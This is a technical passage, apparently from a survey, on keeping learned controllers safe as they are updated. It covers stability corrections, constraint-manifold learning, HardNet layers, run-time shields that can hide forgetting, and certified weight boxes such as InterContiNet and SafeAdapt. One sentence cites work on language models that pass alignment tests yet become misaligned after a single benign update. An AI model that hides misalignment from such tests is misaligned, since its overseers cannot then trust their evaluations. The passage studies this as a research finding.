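The last row of the table shows that the correction doesn't prevent forgetting. With ten motions there are 55 tests, one after the first task, two after the second, and so on. A model that gets each new motion right and every earlier one wrong passes 10 of the 55, or 0.18. Plain sequential training scored 0.18 both with and without the correction. This score and the remembering score of 0.02 together show that the model forgot almost everything, even though the correction still pulled its motions towards the goal.

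Protecting the parameters directly didn't help much either. On the 26 LASA motions, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses still had high errors with the correction, as did plain sequential training. All three received a task embedding as input, so a lack of task labels didn't cause the errors.

The correction only requires $V$ to fall. It doesn't limit the sideways part of a velocity, and $V$ itself changes during training. The goal is easy to preserve because it is at the origin of the coordinates, so the model doesn't have to store its location. A model can therefore forget a curved path completely and still move the hand to the right place along a different one.

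Success in many of the robot tasks depends on the path the robot's hand takes as well as where it ends up. When pouring coffee beans, for example, a hand that reaches the final position by the wrong path may have spilled the beans on the way. The nine tasks were opening a box, shelving a bottle, stacking a plate, pouring coffee beans, folding a mat, carrying an object between obstacles, moving a pan, scooping beans and setting a wine glass upright. Each had nine demonstrations, in which a person guided the arm by hand. The model learned the position and orientation of the robot's hand together, using logarithmic and exponential maps to keep the orientation valid.

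On these tasks, both hypernetworks with the correction performed nearly as well as separate networks and replay of all the old demonstrations. Plain sequential training had median orientation errors of 15 to 19 degrees, and Auddy and colleagues counted anything above about 5 degrees as inaccurate. Auddy, Bergner and Piater (2024), in *Effect of Optimizer, Initializer, and Architecture of Hypernetworks on Continual Learning*, tried 16 combinations of network depth on the same nine tasks. Almost all of them worked about equally well with the correction, while the results without it depended much more on depth.

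The correction helped most when the hand started away from the demonstrated starting point. After training on all 26 LASA motions, Auddy and colleagues tested the small hypernetwork from 100 random starting points per motion, in a box 50 cm wide around the demonstrated start. For some of the robot tasks, they used 90 starting points in a 20 cm box. Several motions diverged without the correction but ended at or near the goal with it. The hand also stayed near the goal when the motion ran 100 or 200 steps longer than the 1,000 in the demonstrations.

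A motion that starts far from the demonstrations can still follow a path that looks nothing like them, and Auddy and colleagues say such cases need new demonstrations. The hand can also hit obstacles even when it converges to the goal, and preventing this requires applying the correction to the positions along the way.

### Moving only along the surface

If a hand has to stay on a surface, the designer can restrict which directions the model can choose. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots that learn by trial and error. Suppose a point at $(x, y)$ must stay on a circle of radius 1, so $c = x^2 + y^2 - 1$ must be zero. The direction $(-y, x)$ runs along the circle. The model chooses a single number $a$, and the point moves with velocity $a\,(-y, x)$. Whatever $a$ is, the rate of change of $c$ is zero at every moment.

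A computer has to move the point in small straight steps, however, and each step leaves the circle slightly. If the radius is 1 metre and each step is 1 cm, 100 steps put the point 5 mm outside. The method therefore adds a pull back towards the surface. Written for velocities, the rule for a configuration $q$ is

$$\dot q = N(q)\,a \;-\; K\,J(q)^{+}\,c(q)$$

The columns of $N$ are the directions along the surface, and $J$ describes how $c$ changes as each coordinate changes. The pseudo-inverse $J^{+}$ converts an error in $c$ into the smallest movement that would remove it, and $K$ sets the strength of the pull. If the pull removes half of the error at each step, the point settles about 0.1 mm outside the circle.

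The same method handles inequalities. To enforce $g(q) \le 0$, it adds a variable $\mu$ and requires $g(q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2 = 0$, which turns the limit into a surface in a larger space. As the robot gets closer to the limit, $\mu$ shrinks and the robot's maximum speed toward the limit falls.

Liu and colleagues tested this method on a circle against one that used the same pull but let the model choose any direction. Restricting the directions led to smaller violations and better learning, because the model explored one dimension instead of two. In a simulated game of air hockey, the restricted method also did better than a "safety layer" that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. But the safety layer had to learn the constraints from data and learned the joint speed limits badly, whereas the restricted method was given the constraints. The air hockey result is therefore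 weak evidence that restricting actions works better than correcting them.

The program has to recalculate the pull often enough. In simulations of a seven-joint arm, the robot learned to hit the puck when the program recalculated the pull at least every 4 milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds, the pull dominated the robot's movements and the robot learned poorly. The simulations assumed a perfect model of the robot's dynamics.

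*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) relaxes that assumption. It proves that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations, so an error in the robot's model leads to a small violation instead of a growing one. The basic convergence theorem requires the robot to start close enough to the permitted set, be able to make the movements the rule demands, and not be at more limits at once than it has control inputs. The starting point matters because the pull can vanish. At the centre of the circle, for example, every direction leads to the surface equally well, so the formula gives no direction.

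The guarantee depends on the constraint and the robot's dynamics, so it holds for any model parameters. Liu and colleagues used this to continue training an air hockey policy on a real robot while it played. Restricting the directions in which the robot can move would keep it within the limits even during a stability gap, but the robot could still play badly.

The designer still has to supply the constraint as a differentiable function. When obstacles have complicated shapes, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses learned distance functions, so the robot's safety depends on how accurate those functions are.

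### Layers that enforce a list of limits

Recent work provides corrections that can go at the end of almost any network. One of them, HardNet, handles limits on weighted sums of the outputs. These limits can depend on the input $x$ and have the form $b_l \le A y \le b_u$, where each row of the matrix $A$ defines one sum. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) gives the formula as

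$$y = f(x) + A^{+}\big[\operatorname{ReLU}(b_l - A f(x)) - \operatorname{ReLU}(A f(x) - b_u)\big]$$

For the two arms and the crate, $A$ is the row $(1, 1)$. If the network outputs $(8, 4)$, the sum is 2 newtons over the limit, and the layer subtracts 1 newton from each arm's force. According to the paper, the corrected output is within the limits for every input and every parameter value, provided that no row of $A$ is a linear combination of the others.

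That condition is restrictive. If two arms each have a force limit, adding a limit on the sum of the forces would violate the condition, because the sum's row is a combination of the other two. *CAffNet* (2026) removes the restriction by splitting the constraints into smaller groups, and it allows any number of constraints. *Pinet* (2025) projects the output onto convex sets more generally. These guarantees don't cover a sphere's surface, because it isn't convex. HardNet++ handles nonlinear equations, but satisfies them only to a chosen tolerance.

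*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) notes that HardNet preserves the network's ability to approximate any function that satisfies the constraints, so in principle, keeping outputs valid doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

The mission-planning paper applies HardNet to a choice among 8,640 possible plans. The layer reduces the probability of every plan outside a certified set to zero, which is equivalent to masking in grammar-constrained decoding. It doesn't decide which plans belong in the set, so it doesn't correct mistakes in it.

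In continual learning, such a layer can also conceal drift. Suppose the network for the two arms has learned to output $(7.6, 2.4)$, and later training on another task adds 20 newtons to both numbers. The raw output is now $(27.6, 22.4)$, which is 40 newtons over the limit. The layer subtracts 20 from each arm and returns $(7.6, 2.4)$, as before. The loss doesn't change, so minimizing it does not correct the drift. If someone later installs a stronger crate and raises the limit to 60 newtons, the arms will push with a combined force of 50 newtons instead of 10.

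Large corrections are a concern even without a sequence of tasks. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* notes that when a layer changes the network's output a lot, it is less clear whether training finds the best solution.

### Shields and the forgetting they hide

A run-time shield checks each action just before a system carries it out. If the action is in the safe set, the shield lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes a safe one, such as the nearest permitted action or an emergency stop. A designer can add a shield to an existing model and change the shield's rules without retraining the model.

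The main objection is that a shield can hide forgetting in the underlying model. For example, a robot's model might propose an unsafe action in 1% of steps before an update and in 30% after it. A perfect shield would block all of these actions, so the recorded violation rate would be zero both before and after the update. If the shield missed one unsafe action in 1,000, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, the update would raise the violation rate from 1 to 30 per 100,000 steps.

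Retraining can make this worse. A replay buffer that records only the actions the robot carried out will slowly fill with the shield's substitutes. The model would learn to imitate these actions, which are safe but may do the task poorly. If training instead credits the model's unsafe proposals with the rewards the substitutes earned, it does little to discourage those proposals.

Recording how often the shield intervenes and how much it changes the action would reveal the problem in the example, but this isn't enough in general. In Auddy and colleagues' experiments, a forgotten motion could follow the wrong path and still descend fast enough to need no correction. An operator therefore also has to test the model on its old tasks and compare the results with the original demonstrations.

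The shield is still worth keeping, because a robot that has forgotten its task is better off with one. But a clean safety record is not evidence that the model still works.

### When the valid range changes

A shield with fixed rules can also become outdated. For example, a following distance that is safe in light traffic may be too short when traffic is dense and aggressive. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a system that updates the rules as conditions change.

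LILAC+ estimates the current conditions and predicts how they will develop. In the experiments, a simulated car had to merge onto a motorway, and the conditions were the density of the traffic, the aggressiveness of the other drivers and the noise in the car's sensors. The system uses the estimates to set three kinds of constraint:

- Context-based constraints set limits such as the gap to the car in front and the time to a possible collision.
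- Adaptation-speed constraints tighten these limits when conditions are likely to change faster than the system can adapt. The system judges its own speed by the largest recent change it handled without an emergency action.
- Budget constraints spread a total allowance of risk over the remaining steps.

The budget works as follows. If $B$ is the remaining allowance and $N$ the number of steps left, the most risk that a single step may take is roughly

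$$\tau = \frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + aR + b\max(0,\ \rho - 1)}$$

where $R$ is the predicted level of danger, $\rho$ is the required speed of adaptation divided by the achievable speed, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. With an allowance of 10 and 100 steps left, each step may take a risk of 0.1 in calm conditions. If the danger and the speed terms each add 1 to the denominator, the limit falls to about 0.03.

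A shield replaces any action that breaks any of the three kinds of constraint. LILAC+ also penalises the model during training for breaking the constraints, to steer it towards proposing safe actions itself.

The table shows results averaged over 30 runs under the strongest changes in conditions. A violation is a time step in which the car broke a safety requirement.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
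|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations and accounted for most of the lost reward. LILAC+, which adapts the constraints, removed about two thirds of the remaining violations, with a further 8% loss of reward.

The evidence comes from one simulated driving task, and the system read the current conditions partly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors. The experiments also didn't measure what the model beneath the shield had forgotten, so the objection about hidden forgetting remains unanswered.

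The guarantee is also conditional, because each action satisfies only the constraints that LILAC+ has constructed, and these may be wrong if the estimate of the conditions is wrong or the change is too abrupt to predict. There must also be a safe action to substitute, and a car that has already come too close to the one in front may have none.

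## Certified regions of parameters that keep every update valid

A shield constrains a model's actions, but the model itself can still forget. Another approach is to constrain the parameters so that no later version of the model can break the rule. An update is then valid if the new parameters lie inside a region where every model satisfies the rule, however far they are from the old ones.

The circle example shows the difference. There, a penalty with $k=99$ kept the output within 0.01 of the circle but let it move only 0.014. Now suppose that the model has just two parameters, the output's coordinates $y_1$ and $y_2$, and restrict them to the box

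$$0.99 \le y_1 \le 1.00, \qquad -0.14 \le y_2 \le 0.14$$

Every point in this box is within 0.01 of the circle. Training can move the output as far as $(0.99, 0.14)$, which is ten times as far as the penalty allows and nearer to the circle. This is possible because the box is thin only in the direction that breaks the constraint. The box still covers only about 8 of the 90 degrees to the new target. With a tolerance of zero, no box of any width would fit, so the method suits constraints with some tolerance.

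Testing the current model can't reveal such a region, because a model with good outputs can have parameters close to those of a very bad one. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) demonstrates this for language models, describing models that pass all the standard output-based alignment tests but become severely misaligned after a single benign update.

### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. Let $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ measure how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ with label $y$, and let $\delta$ be the worst acceptable average. A connected set $T$ of parameters that contains the current model is a locally invariant domain if

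$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

where the average runs over the old task's data. In their experiments $\phi$ is the error rate, so $\delta = 0.1$ means that every model in $T$ gets at least 90% of the old task right. The current model on its own satisfies the definition if it is good enough, but a region with one point allows no learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region they can certify.

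The definition does not involve the new data or the training method, so any update that ends inside $T$ is acceptable, even if an adversary chose the data. Certified continual learning instead retrains first and then checks the result. Proof in advance is useful when a full re-test is slow or the old data are gone. For example, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that allow planned updates to models in medical devices only if the manufacturer can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

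Since $\delta$ limits only an average, a designer who needs every output to be valid has to choose a stricter property, as SafeAdapt does.

### Interval bounds on a network with three weights

A region contains infinitely many models, so nobody can test them one by one. Interval bound propagation checks them all at once by replacing each number in the network with a range. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used it to train networks whose predicted labels stay the same under small changes to the input. Here the ranges apply to the weights.

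A tiny version of the mushroom app represents a photograph of a death cap as the number 2. A hidden neuron computes $h = \operatorname{ReLU}(w_1 \cdot 2)$, and the scores are $w_2 h$ for "poisonous" and $w_3 h$ for "edible". With $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ and $w_3 = 1$, the scores are 4 and 2, so the app correctly answers "poisonous".

If each weight can move by up to 0.1, the first weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so $h$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The lowest possible score for "poisonous" is $1.9 \times 1.8 = 3.42$, and the highest for "edible" is $1.1 \times 2.2 = 2.42$. Since 3.42 is greater than 2.42, every model in the box gives the right answer.

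| Each weight may move by | Lowest "poisonous" | Highest "edible" | Proof succeeds? | True smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.42 | 2.42 | Yes | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 2.88 | 2.88 | No | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 2.38 | 3.38 | No | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 4.50 | No | 0 |

The proof works only for changes below 0.2, although the answer is right for any change below 0.5. The bounds are too loose because they combine the smallest $h$ for one score with the largest $h$ for the other, while any real model uses the same $h$ for both. Any box certified with interval bounds is valid, but the method can fail to certify some valid boxes.

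With many examples, the method counts those where the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, which gives a lower limit on accuracy for the whole box. This limit is even more pessimistic because each example gets its own worst-case weights, and no single model has them all. The method needs at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

### Why the largest box may not be the most useful

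A certified box can allow a different range for each weight. In the mushroom network, the largest box by volume that the bounds can certify lets $w_1$ move by about 0.11, $w_2$ by 0.37 and $w_3$ by 0.30. Its volume is over 50% greater than that of the box that lets each weight move by 0.2. The first weight has the smallest range because it affects both scores. If $w_1$ is fixed, the other two can each move by almost 0.5.

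To find a large box in a real network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues adjust its limits $\alpha$ to increase

$$|T(\alpha)| + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_{\text{IBP}}\big(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i\big)\right)$$

Here $|T(\alpha)|$ is the size of the box and $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst case according to the interval bounds. The weight $\lambda$ is a dual variable, like the ones that cap the old loss. Accuracy jumps when a predicted label changes and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct label instead. A final check with the real accuracy determines whether the box is certified.

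In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task came early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues think that the search gains volume mostly from weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that matter for the next task stay almost fixed. They therefore save boxes during the search, certify each one, and use whichever gives the lowest loss on the new task.

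A preview of the new task helps much more. In a test on handwritten digits, a network learned one pair of digits and then another, and had to choose among all the digits without a task label. Inside an ordinary certified box, its accuracy on the second pair averaged 20%. With a small sample from the second task, the search could identify the weights that mattered for that task and freeze the other 82.5%, which raised the average to 73%. The best average without the preview was 39%. In all of these cases, accuracy varied widely across the 15 runs. The preview doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only affects which box the search proposes, and the proof concerns the old task.

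### Clamping updates and intersecting boxes

Once a box exists, keeping the model inside it is simple. After each training step, we clamp the weights by moving any weight beyond its limit back to that limit. Suppose a new task pushes the mushroom weights from $(1, 2, 1)$ to $(1.3, 1.5, 1.7)$. The death cap would then score 3.9 for "poisonous" and 4.42 for "edible". If the box lets each weight move at most 0.1 from its old value, clamping gives $(1.1, 1.9, 1.1)$, and the scores become 4.18 for "poisonous" and 2.42 for "edible".

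Unlike an EWC penalty, the clamp holds however strong the new loss is. Since the clamp applies after every step, the guarantee also covers the intermediate models during an update, where the stability gap occurs. The guarantee doesn't weaken over a long series of updates, because the box stays fixed.

With several tasks, the model's parameters must stay inside every task's box. If the first task allows a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 1.05 and 1.3, training on the third task can use values from 1.05 to 1.1. A major reason for using boxes is that the intersection of two boxes is always a box. Finding the intersection of regions of arbitrary shape is NP-hard.

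The intersection always contains the latest model, as long as that model learned the latest task well enough to have a certified box of its own. But the intersection can only shrink as tasks accumulate, and the model may eventually have almost no room to learn.

### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced nested boxes of weights. Its method, InterContiNet, trains each task in two phases. It first moves the centre of the box within the previous task's box. It then makes the new box as wide as the old one permits and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the current accuracy. For instance, if the fraction is 95% and a network reaches 95.3% accuracy on its first task, its accuracy on that task's training examples can never fall below about 90.5%.

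The guarantee carries over to later tasks because a smaller box can't contain a worse model than the larger box around it. (The paper's theorem prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the accuracy guarantee uses the correct direction.)

The table shows average accuracy after five tasks of two categories each. "Labelled" means the network had a label showing which task each image came from. Without the label, it had to choose between the same two answers for every task.

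| Method | Digits, labelled | Digits, unlabelled | CIFAR-10, labelled | CIFAR-10, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 97.0% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 77.0% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 72.6% | 69.5% |

InterContiNet did about as well as EWC or better while also giving a guarantee, but distillation was far ahead on the labelled photographs. The guarantees on the photographs were also very weak. For CIFAR-10, Wołczyk and colleagues required the method to keep only 10% of the accuracy it had reached, which is well below the 50% accuracy of guessing between two categories. On the digits they required 80% or 90%, which is a meaningful guarantee.

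A low fraction leaves the boxes wide enough for later learning. In a test on pictures of clothing, even a fraction of 5% kept accuracy on the first task above 90%, though no proof guaranteed this. InterContiNet could still learn at the end of a longer sequence of 20 tasks.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for accepting any box that meets the threshold, and for numerical instability. The learning rates for its box widths ranged from $10^{-20}$ to 1,000 across the original experiments. Their own search took 43 seconds in total on two digit tasks, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 15 for EWC.

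A later method, *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024), uses a hypernetwork to turn ranges in a small embedding space into ranges of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it puts no hard limit on changes to the hypernetwork's own weights, so later training can still change the ranges it generates.

### Larger models and finite samples

Over 100 runs on five digit tasks, the method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues was competitive with EWC and distillation when the task was to choose among all the digits. When the task was only to tell odd digits from even ones, the method kept more of its accuracy on the first task than EWC and distillation did. InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed. Stored examples helped a lot, because they let the method compute a new box around the latest model when the old one prevents further learning. With 15,000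 stored examples, the method beat a standard replay method called A-GEM on the harder version of the task.

The networks in these digit tests had only two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task, then updated and certified only its final part. They did the same with five language models that turn text into lists of numbers. A single linear layer on top of each model learned to detect hate speech in one dataset and then adapted to five others, and the method gave useful guarantees on the first dataset.

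Restricting the method to one linear layer avoids much of the pessimism, because no uncertain $h$ feeds into several scores. The interval bounds then give the exact worst case for each example. But the results concern a small classifier applied to a language model's output, so they don't guarantee anything about the text a language model generates.

All of these bounds are for the examples in the calculation, whereas the definition concerns the whole distribution they came from. Hoeffding's inequality bridges the gap. If $\hat\phi$ is the worst-case error rate over $N$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\beta$ the true error rate of every model in the box is at most

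$$\hat\phi + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

For 99% confidence, the extra term is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 10.7 with 200. A guarantee of 90% accuracy from 1,000 examples therefore requires the interval bounds to certify at least 94.8% accuracy on those examples. Wołczyk and colleagues did not make this correction and acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the training set.

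The inequality requires examples that were not used to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the examples should be separate from the training data, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset for training and for the search. A careful user would keep a third set for the final check. Even then, the guarantee covers only inputs from the old distribution.

### Safe actions on a frozen lake

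*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids sampling by using two problems small enough to list every relevant situation. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones. The new task changes the positions of the holes in the first problem and the apples in the second.

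The method needs a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state, such as a hole. A program uses this rule to list every safety-critical state, meaning one with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions in each. It then searches for a box of parameters in which the agent's most probable action is safe in every listed state. The agent learns the new task with PPO, and the program clamps the parameters to the box after each step.

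Which action comes top is a yes-or-no matter with no gradient, so the search needs a smoother condition. It uses the total probability $p$ of the safe actions. If a state has $n$ safe actions, the condition is

$$p > \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The average probability of a safe action is $p/n$, which is more than $1/(n+1)$, so the most probable safe action also has probability more than $1/(n+1)$. The unsafe actions together have probability less than $1/(n+1)$, so each is less probable than that safe action. The most probable action overall is therefore safe.

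When three of four moves are safe, their combined probability must exceed 75% to guarantee that the most likely move is safe. The threshold can't be lower in general, because if each move has 25%, all four are tied, and the slightest change could put the unsafe one on top.

The top action can be safe even when the total probability of safe actions is below the threshold. For example, if only one of five actions is safe and it has a probability of 25%, while the others have 18.75% each, the total is well below the required 50% but the top action is safe. Raising the total without reaching the threshold can even make the top action unsafe. If two safe actions have probabilities of 45% and 15%, and an unsafe one has 40%, the total is 60% and the top action is safe. If the probabilities change to 38%, 23% and 39%, the total rises to 61%, but the top action is now unsafe. The search therefore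 has to enforce the threshold rather than just increase the total.

Sharpening the probabilities makes the condition easier to meet. Raising each of the five probabilities in the first example to the tenth power and rescaling them gives the safe action a probability of about 82%. The order of the actions stays the same, so a proof about the sharpened probabilities also holds for the original agent. SafeAdapt's formula has a temperature setting for this sharpening.

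The table compares SafeAdapt's results with those of EWC and unprotected training, all averaged over ten runs. Before the new task, the agent was completely safe and had an old-task reward of 1.00 on the 4 by 4 lake and 1.96 with the apples.

| Result after learning the new task | Unprotected | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: critical states handled safely | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake: safe episodes on the old task | 10% | 60% | 100% |
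| Frozen Lake: old-task reward | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Frozen Lake: new-task reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: critical states handled safely | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: safe episodes on the old task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: old-task reward | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Poisoned Apple: new-task reward | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

On the lake, EWC preserved the safe choice in 94% of the critical states, but only 60% of episodes were safe, because a single wrong choice on the agent's route makes an episode unsafe. Both methods solved the new task completely, so EWC did not lose safety by learning that task better.

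With the apples, the EWC agent also forgot some safe choices, but its episodes stayed safe because it never reached the states where it would have chosen wrongly. It might have reached them from a different starting position. SafeAdapt's guarantee doesn't depend on the starting position.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often EWC fails, and the experiments used a single penalty weight of 5,000. A heavier penalty might have preserved more safety. SafeAdapt's 100%, by contrast, follows from the proof, and the runs are consistent with it.

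The guarantee covers only safety on the old task. It doesn't protect the agent's reward there, which with the apples fell by more than half under SafeAdapt, exactly as it did without protection. The agent may also fall into the new lake's holes while it learns where they are.

### Loose bounds and missing policies

The most serious practical objection is that pessimistic bounds produce small boxes. The problem grows with depth because uncertainty in an early layer spreads through all the later ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to end up effectively frozen.

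Interval bounds can be weak for ordinary networks, but Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained with the bounds in its loss adapts until they become tight. They showed this for changes to inputs. Training the first task in the same way for changes to weights might leave wider boxes for later tasks. More precise methods of computing bounds also exist, but they take longer.

Even exact bounds wouldn't ensure that the box contains a good model for the new task, and Anisimov and colleagues say their theorem doesn't promise this. In a second set of lakes, SafeAdapt solved the new task every time on 4 by 4 and 6 by 6 grids, but only 88% of the time on an 8 by 8 grid. EWC always solved the new task on the 8 by 8 grid, but only 12% of its episodes on the old task were safe.

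Part of the difficulty can come from the first task. A network trained on only two digits becomes so confident in those labels that its weights have to move a long way before it predicts any other. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reduce this distance by also training the network on random noise and penalising it for favouring any label. But some tasks conflict, and then no box can satisfy both. The model will fail to learn the new task, which its operator can see from the new task's results. If training uses a penalty instead of a box, the operator may see good results on the new task and miss the damage to the old one.

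### From small grids to robots

SafeAdapt needs a finite list of states, which a robot arm with continuous joint angles doesn't have. In principle, interval arithmetic can handle a range of inputs and a range of weights at once, so one calculation could cover a region of arm positions, but the bounds would be looser than for either range alone. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous problems for future work.

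Every critical state also needs a safe action. On slippery ice, where a step may veer to either side, a cell between two holes might have none, since any move could end in a hole. The rule for marking actions treats an action as unsafe if it has even a tiny chance of failure, so this requirement would exclude many problems in which some risk is unavoidable.

The proof assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. Reinforcement learning agents often sample their actions instead, especially while they are still learning. If safe moves are guaranteed only to have more than 75% of the probability, an agent that samples could make an unsafe move almost a quarter of the time. Over 20 critical states, the guaranteed chance of staying safe would be only $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. For the guarantee to hold on a real lake, the operator has to switch off random exploration there.

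Finally, someone has to state the property before the update. Coursey and colleagues observe that under hard constraints an agent must never forget safety-critical behaviour, and a certified box prevents this forgetting for the behaviour it covers. But a box can become outdated, like the fixed shields that Tomashevskiy set out to improve. If a new hole opens in the old lake, the box still preserves the agent's behaviour around the old holes, including any route that now leads into the new one.

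A designer can add the new hole to the list and compute another box only if the current agent already avoids that hole. Otherwise the agent must first learn to avoid it, and the old box may not contain any parameters that avoid both the old holes and the new one. If the old holes have frozen over, the designer can discard their box so that the agent can use a wider range of parameters. If they haven't, the designer has to replace the old box with one around a different safe model, which requires the original list of states or stored examples.
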